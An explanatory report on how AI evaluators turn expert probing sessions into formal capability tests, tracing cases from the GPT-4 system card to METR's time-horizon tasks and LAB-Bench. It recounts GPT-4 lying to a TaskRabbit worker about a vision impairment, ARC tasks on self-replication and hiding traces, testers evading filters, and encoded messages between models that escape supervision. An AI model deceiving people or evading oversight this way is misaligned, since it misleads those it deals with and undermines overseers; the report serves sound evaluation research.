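# Using exploratory expert probing to build formal AI capability tests

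## Expert probing, formal tests and why evaluators combine them

Before a developer releases a new AI model, its own staff and outside evaluators try to find out whether the model could help someone cause serious harm. The usual concerns are chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Evaluators let specialists explore the model freely and also run scored tests, which they often build from what the specialists noticed. Developers use the scores when they decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

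Suppose a virologist spends an afternoon with an unreleased model. She describes an experiment that has gone wrong, and the model names the likely fault, which she thought only people with years in a laboratory would spot. She sends the developer a transcript and a page of notes. An evaluator could also run the Virology Capabilities Test on the same model and get a percentage score. The test has 322 questions built around laboratory scenarios. PhD-level virologists wrote them, as Zhang notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

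The afternoon's session shows that the model can do this one task, at least once and at least with a virologist asking the questions. If a colleague repeats the exchange and gets the same answer, the finding is hard to dismiss. But the session doesn't show how often the model would succeed, or whether someone without her training would have known what to ask and recognised a good answer. She may have revealed much of the solution in how she phrased the problem, and a textbook might have helped her just as much.

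The percentage shows how often the model gets such questions right under one set of instructions, and an evaluator can compare it with the score of last year's model or next year's. It doesn't measure skills that the 322 questions leave out. It is also a poor predictor of what happens when a person works with the model for weeks, asking again after failed attempts. Zhang considers this the main limit of automated tests.

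*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies part of this difference. The paper is a preprint from a vendor's research lab and deals with harmful outputs, but the arithmetic also applies to abilities. If a method of probing raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce a given output at all by 1/ε, or 20 when ε is 5%. This assumes that a capable model would certainly have produced the output; otherwise the factor is smaller. If even a capable model produces the output only rarely, a run of failures barely changes the odds.

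For questions about frequency, however, the value of a test with no failures depends on how rare the failures are. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in 100 or one in 200. On Kaur's formula, 520 prompts with no harmful answer shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. Krueger's claim is about right for rare failures but too strong for common ones.

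An expert's failure to find a dangerous capability in an afternoon of probing is harder to interpret. It is good evidence of safety only if she would probably have succeeded with a dangerous model and probably failed with a harmless one. Kaur calculates that with success rates of 90% and 10%, one failed attempt provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark for a one-in-1,000 harm. Kaur chose those rates to illustrate the formula. To learn the rates for a real virologist, evaluators would have to watch her work on models whose abilities they had already established.

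### The basic terms

In expert probing, a domain specialist interacts with a model to explore what it can do, without following a fixed list of questions. A campaign is a round of probing that covers one model or one risk area. A formal test is a fixed set of tasks with fixed instructions and grading rules, which evaluators can rerun on other models. Most benchmarks are formal tests in this sense. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks.

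Seeds link expert probing to formal tests. A seed is a recorded observation or prompt from probing that test writers use to build tasks. The term comes from *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which describes testers' prompts as the "seed set" of a later evaluation. The virologist's transcript is a seed. To turn it into a task, someone has to decide what a right answer must contain and write a rubric, the rules for giving full, partial or no credit. Often an automated grader, which is a language model, then applies the rubric, and evaluators check its marks against those of human experts. The capability the test is meant to measure is called the construct. In the virology case, this is something like practical laboratory judgement, but the score is the share of answers that satisfied the rubric, and a model can raise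 its score without gaining that judgement.

A threat model describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. Without one, the virologist cannot tell whether what surprised her matters. Developers' published threat models vary in how specific they are. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers and found that the start-up Magic specifies the actor as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not specify an actor.

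Elicitation is the effort that evaluators spend on prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's best performance. It matters because a low score may reflect poor elicitation rather than a lack of ability. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match it to what likely misusers could manage. The Code's examples include more computing time per answer, software tools, better prompts and fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow range of material. Expert probing is also a form of elicitation. An expert can rephrase questions, supply context and follow up, which a fixed question doesn't allow, but a script can try a hundred versions of the same prompt much faster than an expert can.

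A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. A model that scores 40% has beaten specialists if they scored 20%, but not if they scored 90%. An uplift study is an experiment that compares people working with a model against people working without it. Zhang cites one from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search. A human baseline does not measure how much a model helps people, since a model that beats specialists on a written test may still be of little use to a beginner who cannot tell its good advice from its bad.

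A capability threshold is a level of capability that calls for a stated response, such as stronger safeguards, when a model reaches it. The response may be mild, like limiting access to verified users, or severe, like not releasing the model publicly. Zhang cites Anthropic's restriction of its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns as a severe example.

"Red teaming" is the label that laboratories use most, and it causes the most confusion because it covers both probing capabilities and trying to defeat safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues use it for scientists who assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models developed biological protocols, and for testers who got sexual content past an image generator's filters by substituting innocent-looking words. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) also covers crowdworkers, multilingual testing and attacks that one language model generates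 against another. This report is about probing capabilities, but an evaluator cannot always separate that from attacking safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to. For this reason the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, lists breaking safeguards among its elicitation methods and asks developers for a version of the model without the usual refusals.

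### Why evaluators use both

The simplest reason is that a new ability has no benchmark. Ahmad and colleagues find outside experts most useful where reliable benchmarks do not yet exist and nobody has enough experience of the system to know what an ideal benchmark would measure. In their example, testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked to. A test author who had never heard this happen would have had little reason to test for it. After testers recorded it, OpenAI built evaluations that detect departures from the preset voice. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that benchmarks can lag behind new capabilities, especially in complex tasks where a model acts over many steps.

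However, expert probing is expensive, which limits how much data it produces. According to the AI Security Institute, expert work covers fewer areas than automated tests and "usually each scenario is only tested once", which is not enough to estimate how often a result occurs. Results also depend on the experts and their resources, so two models may get different results because different experts tested them. Suitable testers may also become harder to find. Ahmad and colleagues warn that as models improve, testers need to know more to judge how risky an answer is.

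Once written, a formal test costs little to repeat, and evaluators can run it within days on every new model. Ahmad and colleagues therefore regard turning experts' findings into tests as critical to getting value from a probing campaign. But a test covers only what its writers thought of, and it becomes less informative over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a regular cycle in which researchers introduce new benchmarks and developers improve on them, game them and saturate them, meaning that leading models score too high for the benchmarks to separate them. Questions also leak into training data, after which a high score may reflect memory. A testing programme therefore needs new expert findings for as long as it runs, so a single round of expert probing is a poor investment.

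Drafters of safety policies have begun to ask for both formal tests and exploratory probing. A framework text from the research non-profit METR (2025), published with the EU Code in mind, calls for reproducible evaluations and for open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviour.

A serious objection to combining expert probing with formal tests is that both examine only the model's output, not how much more a person could do with the model than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team reports for rarely including a comparison with what motivated people could achieve using ordinary web search, and says the field increasingly turns such findings into metrics anyway. If the virologist never checked whether a search engine would have found the fault, a test of 300 questions modelled on her transcript has the same omission in every question. Combining the two methods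 gives breadth and repeatability, but evaluators still need uplift studies to make the missing comparison, and these take too long to run for every capability of concern. The AI Security Institute's answer is to use human studies to establish what level of capability should cause concern, and then cheaper automated tests to track how close each model comes to it.

### From session to threshold in five steps

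In outline, the route from an expert's session to a decision runs as follows.

1. Probe. Specialists explore the model with a threat model in mind, and with enough freedom to follow up what surprises them.
2. Record. They keep the prompts and the outputs, and note how serious each finding is and how they came to that judgement.
3. Convert to tasks. Evaluators select seeds, fix the instructions and write the rubrics. Anthropic describes using a language model at this stage to generate hundreds or thousands of variations on the experts' inputs.
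4. Grade and compare. Human experts or an automated grader mark the answers, and evaluators set the score beside those of earlier models and a human baseline.
5. Set a threshold. The developer or institute states which result would call for which response, preferably before anyone has seen the new model's score.

OpenAI's probing of GPT-4 before its release led to some later tests in roughly this order. Few programmes go through these steps only once. Anthropic describes a loop in which the developer assesses the model, adds safeguards, and then tests whether they work. The threat model may also change if an expert finds the AI model useful at a step that the threat model left out.

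Other programmes reverse this order. They run their existing automated tests first and send experts to examine whatever looks odd, as the UK's AI Security Institute does in its system of testing tiers. An earlier version of METR's framework text provides for lighter-touch and full evaluations at set points in a model's development, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) recommends applying the more expensive safety evaluations selectively. This saves resources because most models give no cause for alarm in most domains. But it also means that a virologist is called in only after a test has picked up something in virology, so an ability that no test covers does not prompt expert review. The AI Security Institute lists false negatives in the cheap early tests among its open scientific questions.

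## From the expert probing of GPT-4 to later tests

OpenAI finished training its language model GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, more than 50 experts helped OpenAI explore what the model could do and where it might cause harm. OpenAI published the findings in a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and how the developer tested for them. The card is the last part of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

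Researchers later built tests on some of the same subjects that experts had probed in GPT-4. In a few cases, OpenAI has stated that an expert's observation led to a test. In others, we know only that the same people worked on the probing and the test, or that both dealt with the same subject. This is much weaker evidence that the probing led to the test, because people who study AI risks for years will return to the same subjects anyway.

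### The GPT-4 campaign

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022. It looked for people with research or work experience in areas where earlier AI systems had shown risks or where users were becoming more interested in language models. The main fields were fairness, alignment research, trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. The experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts probably affected what they probed and how they interpreted the risks, and that this choice favoured concerns already common in universities and AI companies.

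The experts tested several versions of GPT-4. One, which OpenAI calls GPT-4-early, could follow instructions but had minimal safeguards. Others had safeguards that OpenAI was still developing for the released version, GPT-4-launch. The card doesn't cover the base model, the version before any fine-tuning, because the experts had trouble using it effectively. OpenAI ran the campaign in rounds, starting from a guess about where the risks were highest, adjusting as results came in, and testing again as it added safeguards. This is a sensible way to look for problems, but it can't produce a success rate, because the experts were not all testing the same model.

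The findings on weapons were mixed. Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main risk was that the model could present public but hard-to-find information in a form non-experts would understand. It expected people without formal scientific training to benefit most. But many answers were too vague or impractical to use, and longer answers were more likely to contain errors. The model could modify some known biochemical compounds, but testers could not get it to design new ones. They did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model to develop weapons.

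The cybersecurity experts found fairly limited abilities. GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to process at once, but it did poorly at building attacks that exploited them. It also struggled to identify phishing targets, although it wrote realistic emails when a tester supplied background information about the target. OpenAI was more worried about disinformation. Its testers' results suggested that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor. OpenAI warned that it had cherry-picked the examples in the card to illustrate particular risks, so they show what GPT-4 could produce but not how often it would.

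The comparison with search engines partly answers the criticism that red-team reports rarely include one. But the testers chose the questions themselves, and the time saved may differ a lot between experts and beginners. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, describes a more careful comparison. OpenAI gave biology experts and students research tasks about creating biological threats. Half of them, chosen at random, used the internet and their own knowledge, and the other half also used GPT-4. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. The testers had asked much the same question in 2022 and 2023, but OpenAI presented the study as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and did not connect it with the testers' finding.

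OpenAI also built automated tests during the campaign, mostly to measure how likely the model was to produce hate speech or advice on self-harm or illegal activities when a prompt tried to elicit it. Human reviewers and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) marked the answers, and OpenAI used the results to compare versions of the model during training. OpenAI already had a content policy for these areas, which defined a bad answer. The chemists' findings were much harder to turn into a score, because a content policy doesn't define how much help with chemistry is dangerous.

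OpenAI wrote in the card that the experts' work helped it decide which automatic evaluations to build. A specific example came later.

### Base64 and encoded messages

Base64 is a standard way of writing data with 64 common characters. It turns "Hello" into "SGVsbG8=". Anyone can reverse it with a free tool, so it isn't a secret code, but few people can read it at sight. Experts in the GPT-4 campaign found that the model could convert text to and from schemes like this one. Ahmad and colleagues call this encryption and say the findings "prompted" OpenAI to invest in further evaluations, in which one model encrypts or compresses a text and another tries to recover it.

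In this case, OpenAI staff state that the observation led to the test. Their account is only two sentences long and dates from November 2024, about 20 months after GPT-4's release, but there is no obvious reason to doubt it.

The experts noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, but the evaluations measure whether a message stays intact when one model passes it to another, and they add compression. Ahmad and colleagues don't explain the change. A plausible reason is that two models exchanging messages that people cannot easily read would be harder to supervise than a single model that knows Base64. If that was the reason, designing the test required both the experts' observation and an idea of how the ability could cause harm.

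Evaluators can score such a test without a chemist or virologist by comparing the text the second model recovers with the original. Failures are harder to interpret, since either model could have made the mistake. If the first model used Base64, a simple program can check whether it encoded the text correctly, but no such program exists if the model made up its own way of compressing the text.

Ahmad and colleagues don't say how many tasks the evaluations had or report any scores, so outsiders can't tell from their account how well GPT-4 did. The account is also too old to show whether OpenAI still uses the evaluations in 2026.

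### The TaskRabbit episode and METR's tests

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, had a narrower assignment than most of the other testers. It examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC had access to several early versions of the model, but not the final one, and could not fine-tune any of them. It placed GPT-4 inside a simple program that let the model run code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust.

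ARC tested GPT-4 on parts of this problem. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, making high-level plans, hiding traces on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating autonomously. In the card, OpenAI added that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

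One exchange from these trials became far better known than their conclusion. According to OpenAI's summary, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, apparently half joking, whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and he gave it the answer.

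The run looks less impressive in the transcript the evaluators later published, *The TaskRabbit example*. The opening prompt told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. It also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a payment card and a false name. The model had no web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and typed back what appeared on the screen. The researcher was "fairly forgiving" when a command was ambiguous.

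The worker opened the account, but the model met another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It proposed delegating the puzzle to a copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. The researcher replaced that line with one pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model asked him only after this hint, and the question about the robot came a few messages later. The model never got into the account. The puzzle had expired by the time it submitted the worker's second answer, and the researcher ended the run.

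The researchers' prompt suggested hiring someone, and a researcher's hint suggested asking the worker to solve the puzzle, but GPT-4 itself generated the lie about a vision impairment. The published transcript contains no instruction to deceive the worker, although the false name may have encouraged it, and the evaluators removed the exact wording of some of the prompts. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could lie deliberately in pursuit of a task, but it provides very little evidence about whether GPT-4 could have carried out the task by itself.

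The evaluators gave hints deliberately. They wanted to explore abilities "just beyond the reach of current models", and a model stuck on a trivial obstacle cannot show what it would have done next. In a formal test, the same help would be a serious flaw because the score would depend partly on how much the researcher helped. The team therefore changed the rule when it published its method in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). Researchers could intervene to get around a refusal, but they could no longer help a model that was stuck.

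The link between ARC's trials and this 2023 report is well documented. *The TaskRabbit example* describes the trials in the system card as "earlier iterations of our methodology". ARC's evaluation team took the name METR in December 2023, and METR's website lists ARC's March 2023 update on GPT-4 and Claude among its own research. But the evaluators do not say that the TaskRabbit exchange itself led to any particular task.

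METR's next tests moved further from the original trials. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, contains 189 tasks in 78 families. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. A program scores each answer, for example by checking a file or value the model produced. A conversation with a stranger on TaskRabbit would be hard to score this way, and no evaluator could repeat it exactly.

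In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks to build a measure called the time horizon. These were 97 HCAST tasks, 7 machine learning research tasks of eight hours each, and 66 tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the team recorded how long the successful attempts took. The researchers then ran each AI model about eight times on every task.

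A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and h is the model's time horizon. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so a model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose length equals its horizon. The value of β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's o3 model the fitted horizon was about 110 minutes, compared with two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019. On average the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

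A model with a time horizon of 110 minutes fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the horizon doesn't show that it can be trusted with them. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter, which for o3 would be roughly 18 to 28 minutes. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with limited resources or a changing environment. ARC's original question, whether a program could survive and earn money on the open internet, involves a very messy task. A long horizon on software tasks is relevant to that question, but a model could have one and still fail.

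Kwa and colleagues mention self-replication outside human control among the dangers that make such measurements important, but they give other reasons for inventing the time horizon. They write that existing benchmarks often used artificial tasks, quickly became too easy, and gave no common scale for comparing very weak models with very strong ones. Megan Kinniment, first author of the 2023 report, is among their co-authors. Their work shares people, an organisation and a concern with ARC's trials, but they do not claim that an observation about GPT-4 led to the measure.

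HCAST and the time horizon are still in use in 2026. *Think Fast* used the 11 task families METR has made public to estimate what models can do without writing out their reasoning. But METR's tasks have become too easy for the most capable models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview already had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

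### Andrew White and LAB-Bench

The third connection is a person, the chemist Andrew D. White, whom the *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists in its acknowledgements. The system card also describes how an unnamed tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the scientific literature, looking up molecules and checking what suppliers sell. The model used these tools to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI chose a harmless drug but warned that the approach could also work for dangerous compounds. The example was a good reason to test models together with the tools that people would give them.

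In 2024 White and eight co-authors published LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks (cited in the reference list of *BenchBench-Cloning*, 2026). The tasks include finding information in papers and databases, reading figures, working with DNA sequences and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The protocol questions, called ProtocolQA, were multiple-choice, and models did badly on them at first. OpenAI then wrote its own version of ProtocolQA without answer options for the system card of o1, a model it released in 2024.

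Removing the multiple-choice options brought the test closer to the skill that matters, because a scientist whose experiment has failed doesn't get a short list of possible causes. It also stops a model from scoring by elimination or lucky guesses. However, someone must decide which free-text answers count as correct, whereas a multiple-choice test needs only an answer key.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) confirms that OpenAI made its own open-response version of ProtocolQA. No comparable statement confirms the earlier step, from White's probing to LAB-Bench. White is also a co-author of *LABBench2*, which presents the original benchmark as an attempt to test practical research work instead of textbook knowledge. The subjects also differ, since the tester in the system card was exploring how to search for compounds with tools, while ProtocolQA is about mistakes in laboratory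 procedures. White's experience with GPT-4 may well have influenced his ideas about what to test, but we can establish only that he took part in both projects.

Laurent and colleagues report that models have already nearly saturated some parts of LAB-Bench or scored above humans on them. Their successor to it, LABBench2, has more than 1,900 tasks, mostly without answer options and in more realistic settings. For example, a model might have to find the right paper before it can answer a question about a figure in it. In the categories the two benchmarks share, models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on LABBench2.

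The new tasks include 125 protocol questions, known as ProtocolQA2. To write one, an expert takes a real protocol, sometimes an unpublished one, and introduces an error that would clearly make the experiment fail, such as a wrong incubation temperature. The expert then describes the failed result and asks what caused it. The prompt includes an instruction to name only one error, because models tend to suggest several changes and could otherwise get credit for a long list that happened to include the right answer.

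Models still had room to improve on these questions in mid-2026. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports ProtocolQA2 scores of 62% for Gemini 3 Pro with tools, 59% for Claude Opus 4.6 with tools, and 63.2% for the paper's own system, ProtoPilot. If the test used all 125 questions, ProtoPilot's lead over Gemini is one or two questions, which is too small to rank them reliably. Stronger models have appeared since, so the room for improvement may already be smaller.

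Other benchmark writers now draw on experts' work without asking them to invent errors. *K-Bench* (2026) describes BenchBench-Protocol, a test whose tasks come from changes that scientists had made to published protocols. This keeps the tasks close to real laboratory work. But a real change may be one of several reasonable ones, so graders have to use weighted rubrics instead of an answer key.

### DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o

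The link between probing and testing is as explicit for two later products as in the Base64 case. Open-ended probing of one of them, the image generator DALL-E 3, revealed gaps in its safeguards against misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI built automated evaluations for some of these areas, using GPT-4 to generate more prompts from the ones the testers had written.

In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites a user's request before it reaches the image generator, and OpenAI's test examined this step. Ahmad and colleagues explain that a classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether the language model refused each unacceptable prompt or rewrote it enough to comply with OpenAI's policy. The evaluators could therefore test many prompts without looking at the images. But a rewritten request might look harmless and still lead to a harmful image, as when testers of DALL-E systems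 got past the filters with innocent-looking words. Using GPT-4 both to write prompts and to judge the results is also risky, because if it fails to recognise some kind of request as harmful, it may neither generate such requests nor flag one that gets through.

With GPT-4o, the difficulty was deciding exactly what had gone wrong when the model imitated users' voices. The imitation could help fraudsters, but it was also unpleasant for ordinary users, and a test for fraud would have missed most of the problem. Testing for any departure from the preset voices let evaluators count a failure without deciding whether it was dangerous.

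The GPT-4o recordings also led to evaluations unrelated to voice imitation. Because the testers had many different voices and accents, OpenAI used their data to test how the model performed on standard benchmarks with a range of speakers, and whether it refused requests as it should. OpenAI could not have done this with only a written note that the model sometimes copied voices. Ahmad and colleagues give no task counts or scores for either product, and it is unclear from their account whether OpenAI still runs these tests in 2026.

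By the time of the o1 models in 2024, OpenAI treated creating tests as a normal part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists it as the last of four steps, after choosing the testers, choosing the model versions and preparing the instructions. OpenAI checks the quality of the testers' data before reusing them. It had already explained in its submission to the standards agency that the data are not a test in themselves, because experts in a campaign cover many risks thinly. Evaluators still have to collect more examples of each problem and have specialists label a reference set of answers.

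## How an exploratory expert campaign is run and recorded

Before the first expert starts work, the organisers of a campaign make most of the choices that affect later tests. They choose the experts, the model version, the instructions, the software and the number of hours, and decide what the experts must write down. Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct because the model version may no longer be available when someone writes a test.

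### Choosing the questions and the experts

At OpenAI, staff usually choose the initial risk areas, because they have seen early test results and know what to expect of the model. Ahmad and colleagues recommend pairing each area with a starting hypothesis about who might harm whom, and how. For the natural sciences, they suggest asking whether the model changes the speed, accuracy or cost of dangerous work, or the expertise it requires. Outside experts can then narrow these questions or add their own. Anyone who later writes a test needs to know which question the expert was answering.

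Evaluators can't write a good rubric for a subject that no expert has explored, and one or two experts may not be enough. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that Anthropic used more than a dozen experts in biology but only two in chemical weapons. If two experts disagree, it is hard to know whom to believe. Larger panels also disagree. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that experts reached mixed conclusions about Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

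It is less clear how specialised the experts need to be. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 compares two teams that included plant disease specialists with three that included general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Five teams are too few to settle the question. In its wider probing, Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A generalist's transcript may therefore be a good source of questions, but a specialist should check the answers before they go into an answer key.

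Specialists can also supply material that a test writer wouldn't find in print. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, had three of its scientists probe OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. In one exchange, they described the samples and aim of an unpublished study, and SecureBio reports that the model proposed experiments that largely matched those in the study. This is a promising seed for a formal test because the answer is unlikely to be in the model's training data.

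### The model version

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four points at which experts can test a model: before it has any safeguards, with some of them, with all of them, and after release. Testing a version without safeguards gives an early idea of what the model can do, but such versions are harder to use, and the developer may have to prepare them specially. The results may also be out of date by the time the model is finished. Testing after release shows what users get, but only once they already have access to it.

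To test capability, experts need a version of the model that answers their questions. SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. The filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were off, but the model itself had also learned to refuse. Two experts met so many refusals in their own areas of virology that SecureBio struggled to establish how much the model knew. It was also difficult to compare the model with GPT-5.4, which had different safeguards. A test built from those exchanges would measure the model's willingness to answer at least as much as its knowledge.

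SecureBio's experts tested a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released to a limited group in June 2026. A railfree version, which other evaluators call a helpful-only model, has no filters and does not refuse requests. The choice of version can change the result. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the railfree version set a new record on a task about getting past the safety checks that DNA suppliers apply to orders, while the version with safeguards refused the task.

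Helpful-only versions can also distort an assessment. Anthropic's experts probed a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found it overconfident and poor at telling good plans from bad ones. Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses are somewhat worse in that version than in the standard one, which modestly lowered its confidence in its assessment. An evaluator building a test around such weaknesses would have to run it on both versions to see how much removing the refusals contributed to them.

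### Instructions, software and hours

For exploratory work, OpenAI often lets experts test the model as they choose. For more structured work, it may specify the subjects and threat models in advance. Open-ended instructions are better for discovering something nobody expected, but they may yield only one example of each finding. Directed instructions produce more examples of each finding, which makes a test easier to write, but they mostly turn up problems the organisers already had in mind. Organisers can also set a scenario or goal and let the expert decide how to approach it.

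The software affects what experts notice. Ahmad and colleagues describe three kinds that OpenAI has used. Direct access through code lets a technically skilled expert run the same prompt many times. The ordinary consumer product comes closest to real use. A specialised feedback platform can show several answers to one prompt side by side and ask the expert set questions about them. If the model gets a prompt right only one time in four, an expert using this platform will probably notice. In a chat window she sees one answer, so whether she records a success or a failure is partly luck.

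Experts rarely have much time. SecureBio's three scientists spent about 22 hours in total on GPT-5.5. Clarke (2026), who leads AI safety work at Faculty, which tests models for developers, writes in *Beyond manual red teaming* that experts sometimes get as little as 10 hours to explore an entire area of misuse and may lose part of that to questions that lead nowhere. In 10 hours an expert can follow only a few lines of questioning in depth, so a test based on the expert's notes will mostly cover what the expert happened to try.

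### The written record

OpenAI usually asks experts to document findings in a set format. The common elements, according to Ahmad and colleagues, are the prompt and the output (or the whole conversation), the category of the finding, a risk rating such as low, medium or high, and notes on how the expert chose the rating. The notes are probably the most useful part for anyone writing a rubric, because they record why the expert found one answer more worrying than another.

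Even with all these fields, a record may be too thin to turn into a test. Suppose a baker probes a model's knowledge of bread and files the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Asks why a sourdough loaf rose well but collapsed in the oven; mentions that the dough was slack and the kitchen warm |
| Output | Gives too long a rise as the cause; suggests cutting it from six hours to four |
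| Category | Baking, finding faults |
| Rating | High |
| Reasoning | It took me years to learn this. A beginner would never have worked it out. |

The baker doesn't mention how many times she asked. If the model was right on her only attempt, it may well be right most of the time. If she asked 20 times and reported the only correct answer, the success rate may be only 5%. An evaluator who then runs the question five times has a 77% chance of seeing no correct answer, and can't tell whether the task is badly written or the success was rare.

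She doesn't name the model version either. An obvious check on a new task is to run it on the model that inspired it and see whether the result repeats. Nobody can do this without knowing the model's version, settings and tools (the model may have searched the web).

It is also unclear what the baker already knew. Her prompt includes the two clues that point to the answer, the slack dough and the warm kitchen, perhaps because she had guessed the cause. A beginner might have written only that the bread was flat. The evaluator has to decide whether to leave the clues in, because the question measures a different ability without them. The baker's rating is unreliable for a similar reason, since she is guessing what a beginner could work out and didn't check a cookbook.

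An evaluator could still write a question about collapsed loaves, but it would be a new question, and a model's score on it wouldn't show whether the baker's finding was correct.

Experts in real campaigns have the same difficulty judging what others would know. Anthropic reports that several experts who probed Claude Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that this might partly be because people miss errors outside their own field. If each record included the expert's level of knowledge on the topic, evaluators could have specialists recheck the findings that came from non-specialists.

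Ahmad and colleagues don't include the number of attempts, the model version or the expert's prior knowledge among their common elements. OpenAI's software may log the first two automatically, but Ahmad and colleagues don't mention it. They expect records to become more detailed as conversations get longer and models use more tools. In a long conversation, the expert's tenth question depends on the model's ninth answer, so an evaluator can't simply replay the expert's questions to a different model.

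When a model refuses, the record also needs to include what else it said. SecureBio found, in both its experts' conversations and its automated tests, that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a request and then gave part of the answer anyway. If the experts had recorded only whether the model refused, these cases would have looked safe.

### Anthropic's biology project of 2023

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes an early campaign that aimed to produce tests as well as findings. Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, probing whether its model could provide harmful biological information. SecureBio's experts spent nearly seven times fewer hours on GPT-5.5 in 2026.

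Anthropic and the experts began with threat models that defined what information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be to cause harm. Frequency matters because an attacker usually needs many correct pieces of information rather than one alarming answer. If a plan required ten pieces and the model got each right 80% of the time, independently, it would get all ten right only about 11% of the time. The project therefore needed tests as well as conversations.

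The experts worked through a secure interface built for the project, without the safety monitoring and enforcement that Anthropic applied to its public product. They still had to learn how to talk to the model and get around its refusals, which presumably took some of the 150 hours.

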